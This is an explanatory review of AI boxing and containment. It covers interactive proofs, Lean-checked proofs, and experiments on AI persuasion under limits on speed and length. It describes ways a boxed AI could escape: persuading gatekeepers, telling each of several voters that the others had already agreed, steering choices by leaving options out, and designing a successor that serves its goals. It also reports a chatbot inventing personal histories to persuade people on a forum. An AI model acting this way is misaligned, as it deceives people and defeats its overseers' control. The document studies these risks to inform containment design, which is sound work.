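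*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes methods in which a weak verifier questions a much stronger prover, as an alternative to reading a complete proof. In one example, the verifier can't tell red from green, and the prover claims that two wallets have different colours. The verifier puts them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and asks the prover which is which. A prover who sees no difference has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly each time, and about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so 20 times in a row.

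This procedure also leaves hardly any room for a hidden message. The verifier knows whether she swapped the wallets, so after the first round only one answer is consistent with the earlier ones, and any other exposes the prover. But she learns only that the wallets differ, so a prover who called the red wallet green every time would pass, and she would still choose the wrong one.

Carlson describes a similar approach to a hard counting problem. The verifier asks about simpler and simpler versions, chosen partly at random. A prover who lied about the hard version has to keep lying to stay consistent, until the verifier reaches a version easy enough to count herself. This lets a weak verifier check a claim she could never work out alone.

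### The proofs of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It included a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result. In November the company proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

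The November paper is 111 pages long and relies on other new manuscripts. But a reader who wants to know only whether the exponent is 9/4 can start with the formal statement, which Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, found short and readable. The statement describes programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate such programs can approach. The Comparator tool can check that the proof establishes exactly this statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

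Go Check Yourself, an outside site, soon repeated the check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the site rebuilt all 592 modules of the proof and that two separate checkers, one written in C++ and the other in Rust, accepted it. The site also examined a supporting theorem that gives a minimum size for networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. The theorem would be true but empty if no network fitted its definitions, so the site constructed examples that did.

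People can accept a machine-checked result far beyond their own ability without trusting its author, as long as they understand the statement. But even a careful statement may differ from the headline claim. OpenAI's paper allows programs to divide, but the Lean version doesn't. Maier considers the gap small, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division leaves the exponent unchanged over infinite number systems. In December, OpenAI released work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, while the manuscripts claim there are infinitely many.

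The proof checker does not detect a mismatch of this kind. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the outcome as "a theorem that is true and off target". Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original question, which is a lot of work when there are many results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the 372 results OpenAI released in early October. The Lean checking was clearly useful. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that month because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean version.

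The models that found these proofs weren't boxed, however, and people wanted to understand the proofs, not just know that they were correct. OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) is a human-written account of the faster multiplication method. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complained that another of the AI's papers dwelt on routine preparation and buried the key step. A Lean proof existed, but he said it gave him no understanding.

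Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a single bit. If a boxed AI had proved the 9/4 result, the experts best able to use its work would have been the ones pressing to read its explanation, and the design was supposed to close that high-bandwidth channel.

### Questions with no formal statement

Most of what people would ask an oracle isn't mathematics. A reply to *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, an online wish list, objected that many of the items would be hard to state as true-or-false statements in formal logic. One example was making money on the stock market, where the hard part would be finding a theorem worth proving. Similarly, before a checker could verify a proof that a drug does more good than harm, somebody would have to define good and harm and write a mathematical model of the human body.

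Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI take a similar approach. *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* explains that they need a safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification in that model. The verifier may be the easiest part. If the model leaves out a slow effect on the heart, a drug that kills people after ten years can still have a valid proof of safety. If several drugs meet the specification, the AI can still choose which one to offer.

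In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a less restrictive rule, under which a genie may answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that makes the answer clear to every competent person once they know where to look. This could help with medicine or history, where the evidence might be a forgotten trial or a letter in an archive. But people would again be judging the answer, and the AI could mislead them with genuine documents by leaving out one that would have changed their minds.

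Whether to release the AI is the hardest question to formalise. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano suggested that a boxed AI might design a successor and prove that it was friendly. The system would then destroy the original and let the successor send a message out. Yudkowsky commented that people were very unlikely to learn to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano replied that they would need only a formal language for defining friendliness, since the AI could find the proof, but he accepted that writing the definition might be as hard as the original problem. Carlson also acknowledges that the field has no precise definition of safety. A mistake in the definition of friendliness would be far more dangerous than one in a theorem about matrices, because a hostile AI could design a successor that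 met every condition and still served the original AI's goals.

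## Measured AI persuasion under limits on speed and length

A proof checker can't be persuaded, but a person still has to read the oracle's answers to most questions. Researchers have measured how much AI systems can persuade people through text alone, and one team also tested an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a person does. These experiments are better evidence about throttling than the AI-box games because they cover thousands of conversations and include human experts for comparison.

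### The AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders. The team, mostly from Oxford and the AI Security Institute, registered its plans in advance and collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how much higher the final ratings were in its group than in the control group, after adjusting for initial ratings.

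The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by supplying information. The weakest human opponents were ordinary people recruited online. A stronger group consisted of the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The other opponents were 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuader in each of these expert groups won £1,000.

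| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They became about one point more persuasive, which could be chance. (The last row compares them with the AI in the same experiment. By that comparison, the AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching.) The most persuasive of 275 people moved listeners by an estimated 9.9 points, 4.0 fewer than the AI did.

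The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

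This lead over humans is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Its search ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3, a model from 2020. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), an older model won 51.2 per cent of its formal debates against experienced humans and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters. In short text conversations, the newer systems are more persuasive than humans, but not by a huge margin.

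### Fifty words every minute and a half

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI won by writing more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The second experiment therefore included an AI limited to roughly the debaters' pace.

Speed was easy to control. The software held back each reply for a random time that averaged 92 seconds. Length was harder, because models told to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer. The researchers reset the instruction every day to correct the running average, using the formula

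target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model has averaged 60 words halfway through, for example, its new target is (51 − 30) / 0.5, or 42 words. The AI finished with an average of 55.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to an estimated 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

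This supports throttling, but less strongly than it first appears to. The limits cut the AI's output over a whole conversation from about 1,900 words to 350, a drop of more than 80 per cent, but reduced its effect on people by only about 30 per cent, from about 14 points to almost 10. The limited AI was still as persuasive as a skilled human, and the AI-box games suggest that this is sometimes enough to get someone to open the box.

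The limits probably worked by reducing how many factual claims the AI could make. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited one about 12. Listeners rated the limited AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it, but only 7 points lower on how well it understood them. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those that made more claims changed more minds.

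The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, to between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims but was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. This is a problem for any design that relies on gatekeepers to notice wrong answers, at least if they have no time to check them.

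This experiment gives only limited guidance on how short an oracle's messages must be to be safe. The researchers controlled the average length, so some messages were longer than the target. They also limited speed and length together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Above all, their limits were very loose for a low-bandwidth oracle. At five letters a word and five bits a letter, 350 words come to almost 9,000 bits, over 400 times what 20 yes/no answers can carry.

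The experiment shows that a limit of about 50 words per message is much too generous to prevent persuasion. It didn't test one-word answers, and the effect of 50-word messages is a poor guide to them, because a one-word answer contains no argument except what the question supplies. The experiment also didn't include a persuader far above human level or a request for release.

### One message or a conversation

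Operators could instead let the oracle write at length but give it only one message, so that it can't respond to objections. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the AI Security Institute and others, in which more than 42,000 people discussed politics with 19 language models. Conversations were between 41 and 52 per cent more effective than single messages, depending on the model, so a single message kept about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, close to what remained under the limits on speed and length. In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, one-sided information cards also changed about two-thirds as many minds as conversations did.

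Argyle and colleagues (2025) used AI to test theories of persuasion on controversial political issues in the United States. Their results suggest that interactive debate might not have the advantage people expect, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

The meta-analysis does little to settle the matter. Hölbling and colleagues compared conversations with single messages directly and found no significant difference in how well AI did relative to humans. After they adjusted for the model and the topic, AI did about half a standard deviation worse relative to humans with single messages. But that analysis estimated six numbers from only twelve results, and they warn that it may have fitted noise. Containment designers also need to know how much less persuasive the same AI is without conversation, whereas the meta-analysis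 measures whether conversation helps AI more than it helps people.

If a single message is about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation, banning conversation helps but is far from sufficient. A ban would presumably matter more where conversations could otherwise last several hours, as in the AI-box games, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show this.

Limiting what the AI may claim could help more than limiting how much it writes. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could talk people into believing conspiracy theories, but was far less effective when instructed to provide only accurate information. A hostile boxed AI would ignore such an instruction, so an output filter would have to check the facts. The filter would be most useful against an AI that relies on false claims, and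 would not stop one from arguing for its release by citing a disaster it had correctly predicted.

### Getting people to listen

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to hear the AI out. Simon argues that persuading people is much easier than getting their attention. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for effects outside the laboratory. During the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent replied. Of those, 10 to 20 per cent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 people the campaign tried to reach.

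Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an advertisement can't answer objections as a chatbot can.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Simon reports the paper's estimate that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Scarce attention limits the effect of AI persuasion, but on these figures AI persuasion could still be useful.

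People may also resent an AI's attempt to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain about different kinds of campaign contact. Respondents judged contact through an AI less acceptable than contact with a person, and saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. However, they were judging descriptions and hadn't talked to the AI.

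Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their views by 0.36, about ten times as far. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the first effect would be worth about 1 percentage point and the second about 21.

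The hidden campaign failed partly because many of its targets never saw basic income mentioned. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised it with only a third of them. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics of conversation, but 40 per cent still saw no mention. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it would amount to only 0.057 standard deviations per person. Passing remarks evidently persuade much less than open argument, even when they come from an assistant people have used for months.

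In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to such real-world results than to laboratory ones. Linch places current AI somewhere between a median person and a median professional in overall persuasion, which includes building relationships and shaping public opinion. Linch also objects that the donation experiment involved only fractions of a pound and may be weak evidence about larger gifts.

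One case in Linch's own evidence points the other way. In an internal OpenAI test, arguments by its model GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts with the same model on the forum, they reached the 98th percentile. The AI invented personal histories, in one case posing as a rape victim. It was therefore more persuasive in the real world than in the laboratory, at least where people had come to listen and it was free to lie.

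### A listener with a warning

A gatekeeper is more like the forum's users than the voters who ignored a text message. Influence outside the laboratory is weak in large part because people's attention is hard to get. Paying attention to the AI is part of a gatekeeper's job, so that difficulty gives hardly any protection.

Gatekeepers have a protection that most voters lack, because they know the AI may be trying to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how much this helps by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. Without any notice, the chatbot moved people by 12.6 points out of 100. Labelling it as an AI made no difference, and nearly everyone had realised it was one anyway. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide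 its aim. The chatbot moved this group by only 6.3 points.

The warning halved the effect, and people who received it argued back more. The other half remained even though they knew the chatbot's goal. Training and practice might reduce it further, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the warning might become less effective as people get used to it, and a gatekeeper would see it every day for years.

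Warning people about steering is much harder, because they don't know which way the AI wants them to go. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a chatbot that promoted sponsored products to shoppers. When the chatbot was free to persuade as it liked, about 61 per cent of participants chose a sponsored product. When the researchers told participants beforehand that it would promote some products, and labelled those products as sponsored, 55.5 per cent still chose one, a difference that could be due to chance.

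A shopper who would be happy with several products has little reason to resist the one on offer. Operators who ask for a drug and would accept any of five are in much the same position. In the shopping study, instructions to conceal its intent cut the chatbot's success to 40.7 per cent, which offers some reassurance that today's models seem to lose much of their influence when they have to hide what they are doing. That reassurance may not extend to an oracle that leaves four of the five drugs out of its answer, because it can steer the choice without promoting anything.

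Releasing the AI also requires someone to act, and to break a rule by doing so. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier findings that an AI's effect on people's opinions may not predict its effect on their behaviour, and that messages full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action. Their donation experiment shows that AI can change what people do, but giving a few pence to a children's charity is easy and admirable, breaks no rule, and doesn't risk a job or a catastrophe. A 14-point shift in someone's view of a policy therefore can't be converted into a probability of release.

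Even so, a moderate average shift could matter a great deal if it reached the few gatekeepers who were already close to giving in. Suppose gatekeepers' willingness to open the box follows a bell curve with an average of 20 on a 100-point scale and a standard deviation of 10, and that anyone above 50 opens it. About one gatekeeper in 740 would do so before hearing from the AI. If the AI raised everyone's willingness by 14 points, about one in 18 would. A warning that halved the shift would reduce this to about one in 93, still about eight times the original risk. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real rule against release might restrain people in ways that an opinion scale doesn't measure.

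The follow-up results are relevant to designs that require a delay before release. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

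Persuasion by current AI wears off, but a delay of several months would be useless in an emergency, and these studies didn't measure how much persuasion remains after a week. Velez and colleagues give the closest figure. Before their main experiment, they paid some participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later, so about 60 per cent remained. If persuasion to release an AI fades at a similar rate, fewer people would change their minds during a one-week delay than a designer might hope.

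### Language models in the AI's part

An AI-box game with a language model as the prisoner would test some of this directly. Nobody seems to have published a controlled series large enough to give a success rate, but hobbyists have written prompts for such games. One prompt casts Claude as Alex, a superintelligent AI that wants to leave a contained facility, and tells the model to begin by considering whether it is in a test. A human plays an investigator who may not suspect that Alex wants to leave, whereas in Yudkowsky's version the human knows the AI's aim.

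A failed escape in such a game would be hard to interpret. Commercial models often decline to manipulate people, and Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. If a model doesn't try hard to escape, its failure is little evidence about what a model that did try could do. A successful escape would be more informative, but only if the gatekeeper had something to lose by giving in.

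Researchers could build a better test by combining parts of existing experiments. They could show gatekeepers the AI's instructions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did, and offer them a substantial bonus that they forfeit if they press a dummy release button. They could then limit the AI's replies to 300 words, 50 words or a single word, and count how often people press the button under each limit.

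## Whether a far more capable persuader defeats every design

A test with a dummy release button could show how gatekeepers cope with today's models. Nobody can run it with an AI far more persuasive than any human, because no such AI is available, and if one were, the test might be dangerous. People who think such an AI would defeat every design therefore have to argue from what they know about minds, computers and institutions.

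### Operators as insecure systems

*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, compares superhuman persuasion to an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics not yet discovered. Yudkowsky argues that people understand their own minds about as poorly, and that minds are subject to hypnosis, mania and optical illusions. A gatekeeper might see everything a superintelligence did and still not know why it worked. He concludes that boxing can work only on fairly weak AIs, because "the human operators are not secure systems".

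The argument is that the human mind, like any complicated system nobody understands, probably has flaws that would make someone open a box, though it doesn't identify one. Security engineers think about software this way, usually with good reason. But people who attack software can run their own copy and try a million inputs. A boxed AI has only a few gatekeepers, and if the operators reset it after each answer, it can't learn from its failures. Yudkowsky would probably reply that it doesn't need to experiment on the gatekeepers, since its developers will have trained it on an enormous amount of human writing.

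He also concedes that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at something as simple as noughts and crosses, where there are no undiscovered tricks. This matters for the narrower designs, because an oracle that can say only "yes" or "no" is much closer to that situation than one that can talk for hours. The reader's mind is just as complicated in both cases, but the yes-or-no oracle has only two ways to act on it.

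In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) makes a case that doesn't depend on hidden flaws. Linch thinks AI persuasion is within the human range today but could go well past the human peak, and is reasonably likely to do so soon. The AI Linch worries about would be substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, but wouldn't need hypnosis or impossibly good arguments.

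Linch's broad definition of persuasion includes changing what people think others believe. A general might join a coup after hearing that all the other generals support it. The same method could get around a k-of-n rule. An AI that talks to five gatekeepers separately could tell each that the other four have already agreed. If they believed it, nobody would feel responsible for the decision. Gatekeepers can guard against this by checking with one another through a channel the AI can't reach, though the bribery experiment suggests they should still vote in secret.

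### The case for a ceiling

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that people are easy to persuade. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers and religious leaders almost never changes public opinion much. He thinks people are fairly good at deciding whom to trust and, if anything, are too hard to influence.

One explanation is that evolution would have selected against people who gave away food or territory whenever a stranger asked cleverly. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online analysis, uses an argument of this kind to predict that short conversations with untrusted parties will rarely change people's important actions. But it also notes that friends and partners probably have much more influence, and that even without superhuman skill, AI could greatly affect the opinions of people who spent a lot of time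 with it. A gatekeeper who talks to the same AI every working day is no longer dealing with a stranger, which is another reason to rotate gatekeepers.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise the usual experiments because participants who change their minds lose nothing, or lose only a small bonus that goes to charity, and people often give to charity anyway. They also argue that in many fields chance limits how well anyone can perform, and humans are already close to that limit, so extra intelligence would add little.

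*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, says the prediction is already failing. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually out-persuaded humans in one-to-one debates. It also mentions a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly because a companion chatbot had persuaded him. The debates don't answer the objection about what people stand to lose, since nobody lost anything by agreeing. The would-be assassin did have a great deal to lose, but he was one of a chatbot's many users, so his case is weak evidence about the average gatekeeper. It is more relevant to how operators choose gatekeepers, and is a reason to require several of them to agree.

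The reply is stronger on whether humans are near a natural limit in persuasion. Human methods of predicting protein shapes had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. The difficulty had seemed inherent to proteins, but it was a limit of the people studying them. Persuasion could be similar, although people, unlike proteins, can become suspicious of a persuader.

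Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a gatekeeper might still open the box, because their prediction is about people acting against their own interests, and an AI would try to make release look like the gatekeeper's best option. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that trusting a powerful AI will normally be in people's interest, so the risk depends on whether they notice and investigate the occasional answer that is subtly wrong. A gatekeeper would have very good reason to believe the AI's next answer if their child had recovered because of its last three.

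### Bigger models and better talkers

Some measurements also suggest a ceiling on persuasiveness. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 720 messages on ten American political issues, written by 24 models of very different sizes. Each increase in size added less persuasive power than the one before. According to Bocconi University's account of the study, the effect of size disappeared after the researchers adjusted for whether the messages were clear and on topic. The best models already wrote such messages almost every time, so they had little room to improve.

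That ceiling applies to one basic skill, and other methods have since made models more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. Extra training made models more persuasive by up to 51 per cent and better instructions by up to 27 per cent, while model size and personal information about the listener had smaller effects. By 2026, AI was moving listeners further than the most persuasive of 275 humans did (see the previous section), so the best human performance is evidently not the limit, at least for short political conversations.

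That advantage may be limited by how fast people read. The AI tested by Hackenburg and colleagues, which seems to have won largely by supplying more information, wrote about 136 words a minute. Adults read about 240 words a minute, and the participants also had to write replies, so they could not have read everything if the AI had written twice as much. Further gains would have to come from choosing better words. Nobody knows how large those gains could be, and a word limit does much less to prevent them.

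In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford thinks AI's real advantage is that it can hold ordinary persuasive conversations with huge numbers of people at once, and he sees nothing superhuman in the conversations themselves. If he is right, a box helps a great deal, because an AI that can talk to only five people has lost its main advantage, although it would also need to persuade only those five.

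AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that claims about what it can't possibly do are irrelevant. This forecast is a good reason not to rely on today's persuasion scores, but it is a weaker objection to limits that don't depend on the AI's ability. For example, an AI can't send a third answer through a channel that accepts only two, however much it improves itself.

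### Can anyone predict a gatekeeper?

A perfect manipulator would have to know how a particular person will respond to a particular sentence. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no amount of intelligence can remove certain limits on predicting human brains. The argument comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow very quickly. Suppose an error in measuring such a system doubles every second. Measuring it a million times more precisely then gives only about 20 extra seconds of useful prediction, because 20 doublings multiply the error by about a million. A more intelligent observer can't avoid this limit by thinking harder about the same measurements.

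In the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a reader objected that chaotic systems are also easy to steer. If tiny causes have large effects, someone who knows the system's state and rules can control it with very small pushes. The reply was that nobody has that knowledge of a system that is unpredictable in practice.

The objection still has force in a long conversation. An AI that reads each reply before choosing its next sentence can correct its approach without predicting every reaction, much as a driver corrects for gusts of wind. Persuasion also may not need much precision, since human con artists manage without knowing anything about their victims' neurons. But this kind of correction depends on feedback, and operators can withhold most of it by fixing their questions in advance and resetting the AI after every answer. In the experiment with the two shapes, a program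 without feedback still had a small effect.

### What the halting problem rules out

Another argument that containment is impossible doesn't involve persuasion. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually finish or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no tester can always get this right. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, which would make the prediction wrong.

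To get from halting to harm, take any program T and any input I, and build a larger program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Carry out an action that harms people.

The larger program first runs a program T in isolation, where T can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. It does harm if T stops, but not if T runs forever, because then it never reaches the second step. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether T stops. No program can do that for every T, so there is no perfect test for harm.

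For example, T might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. To decide whether the larger program is harmful, the test would have to settle the conjecture, along with every other question that can be put in this form.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that containment is "incomputable". This conclusion depends on their definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to block the AI whenever there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. A strategy that also blocks harmless actions doesn't count. But an operator could prevent all the harm the AI could do by never switching it on, without having to compute whether it would be harmful.

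A permitted list works in a similar way. A program passes on "yes" or "no" and discards every other message, harmful or harmless, without trying to tell them apart. Comparing the output with two words always takes a short and predictable time, and a clock can switch the AI off if it is still calculating after an hour. People must still judge whether either answer could do harm, which may be difficult, but they have two cases to consider instead of every possible program.

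The theorem is more relevant to the decision to release an AI. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine experts testing a perfectly contained superintelligence to see whether they can safely let it out, and ask whether any test could guarantee the right answer. They quote Yampolskiy's view that nobody should ever let an AI out. No test can work for every AI, but operators don't need one that does. They could release only systems built so that each can be individually proved safe.

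Alfonseca and colleagues reply that engineers can verify only very restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, whereas an AI meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would have to take in the state of the whole world. This is a reasonable judgement about present methods, but it isn't part of the theorem. They also point out that people can predict whether many individual programs will halt, even though the general problem is undecidable.

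The claim has also become narrower. In the preprint, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that containment was impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they limit this claim to "total containment" and add that, in the best case, people would have to accept an error rate that could be as small as they liked but never zero. Every design in the earlier sections already allows for some risk.

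Alfonseca and colleagues admit that people accept the same uncertainty about ordinary software. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, but people open apps every day. They doubt that this confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. A hostile AI makes the problem worse because it could search for programs that defeat a safety test, which ordinary programmers rarely write by accident.

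### Answers worth having

Turchin accepts that a very effectively isolated AI would be "rather useless", since people could use it only for abstract mathematics. Most of the designs have the same problem, because an oracle is useful only if its answers can change what people do, and this gives it some control over them.

How much control people hand over to an oracle depends partly on whether they can check its answer. An oracle that names a faulty rack gains almost no influence over the engineers, because they can test the answer immediately.

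Yudkowsky thinks people will never be able to check the most valuable answers. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI's plan affects a world people understand only partly, so they can't tell from reading it whether the results will be good. If they could foresee every effect of the plan, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that field. He adds that a system can be perfectly safe, as a sponge is, and still not stop another company from building a dangerous AI six months later.

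The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a partial counterexample, because people can rely on results that they could not have found and can barely follow. However, a correct theorem can still be harmful. A proof checker would accept a valid proof of a fast method for breaking the world's encryption, even though that proof could do enormous damage. Yudkowsky also asks for much more than most operators would. He wants an answer powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. A proof that an aircraft's control software works would be worthless by that standard, but it would still be useful to an airline.

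An answer can cause harm even if the AI intends none. Turchin cites a story by Stanisław Lem in which an AI changes the composition of toothpaste so that people have fewer children, because it has calculated that this would solve the world's ecological problems. He also imagines an AI that advises generals to launch a nuclear first strike and honestly believes the risk is worth taking. A test for lies or emotional pressure would not flag this advice.

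People also don't always check the answers they could check. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes how an AI could end up in control without leaving its box. After it has been right for long enough, people begin to act on its recommendations automatically, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why. Sotala cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's observation that officials often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame. Following the AI would protect them even better. A doctor who overrides a highly regarded oracle and loses the patient is in serious trouble, because everyone else would have followed it.

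The AI doesn't need to be a great persuader for this to happen, because its record and the doctor's employer do most of the persuading. Neither limits on answer length nor a rule that several people must approve a release will prevent it. Operators could require a sample of decisions to be made without the oracle, which would also show how much difference its advice makes. But doctors might reasonably refuse to withhold advice they believed would save lives.

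### Owners who open the box

Containment also assumes that the people in charge want to keep the AI contained. Sotala lists several reasons why they might release it without any persuasion:

- A company may expect an AI that can act for itself to earn more money, or fear that competitors will use one first.
- Its designers may come to see it as something like a child, and think it wrong to confine it.
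- They may believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is safe.
- Someone who is dying or losing a war may prefer a small chance of rescue to near-certain death.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala adds criminals and terrorists, and suggests that owners might even put an AI in charge of a large corporation.

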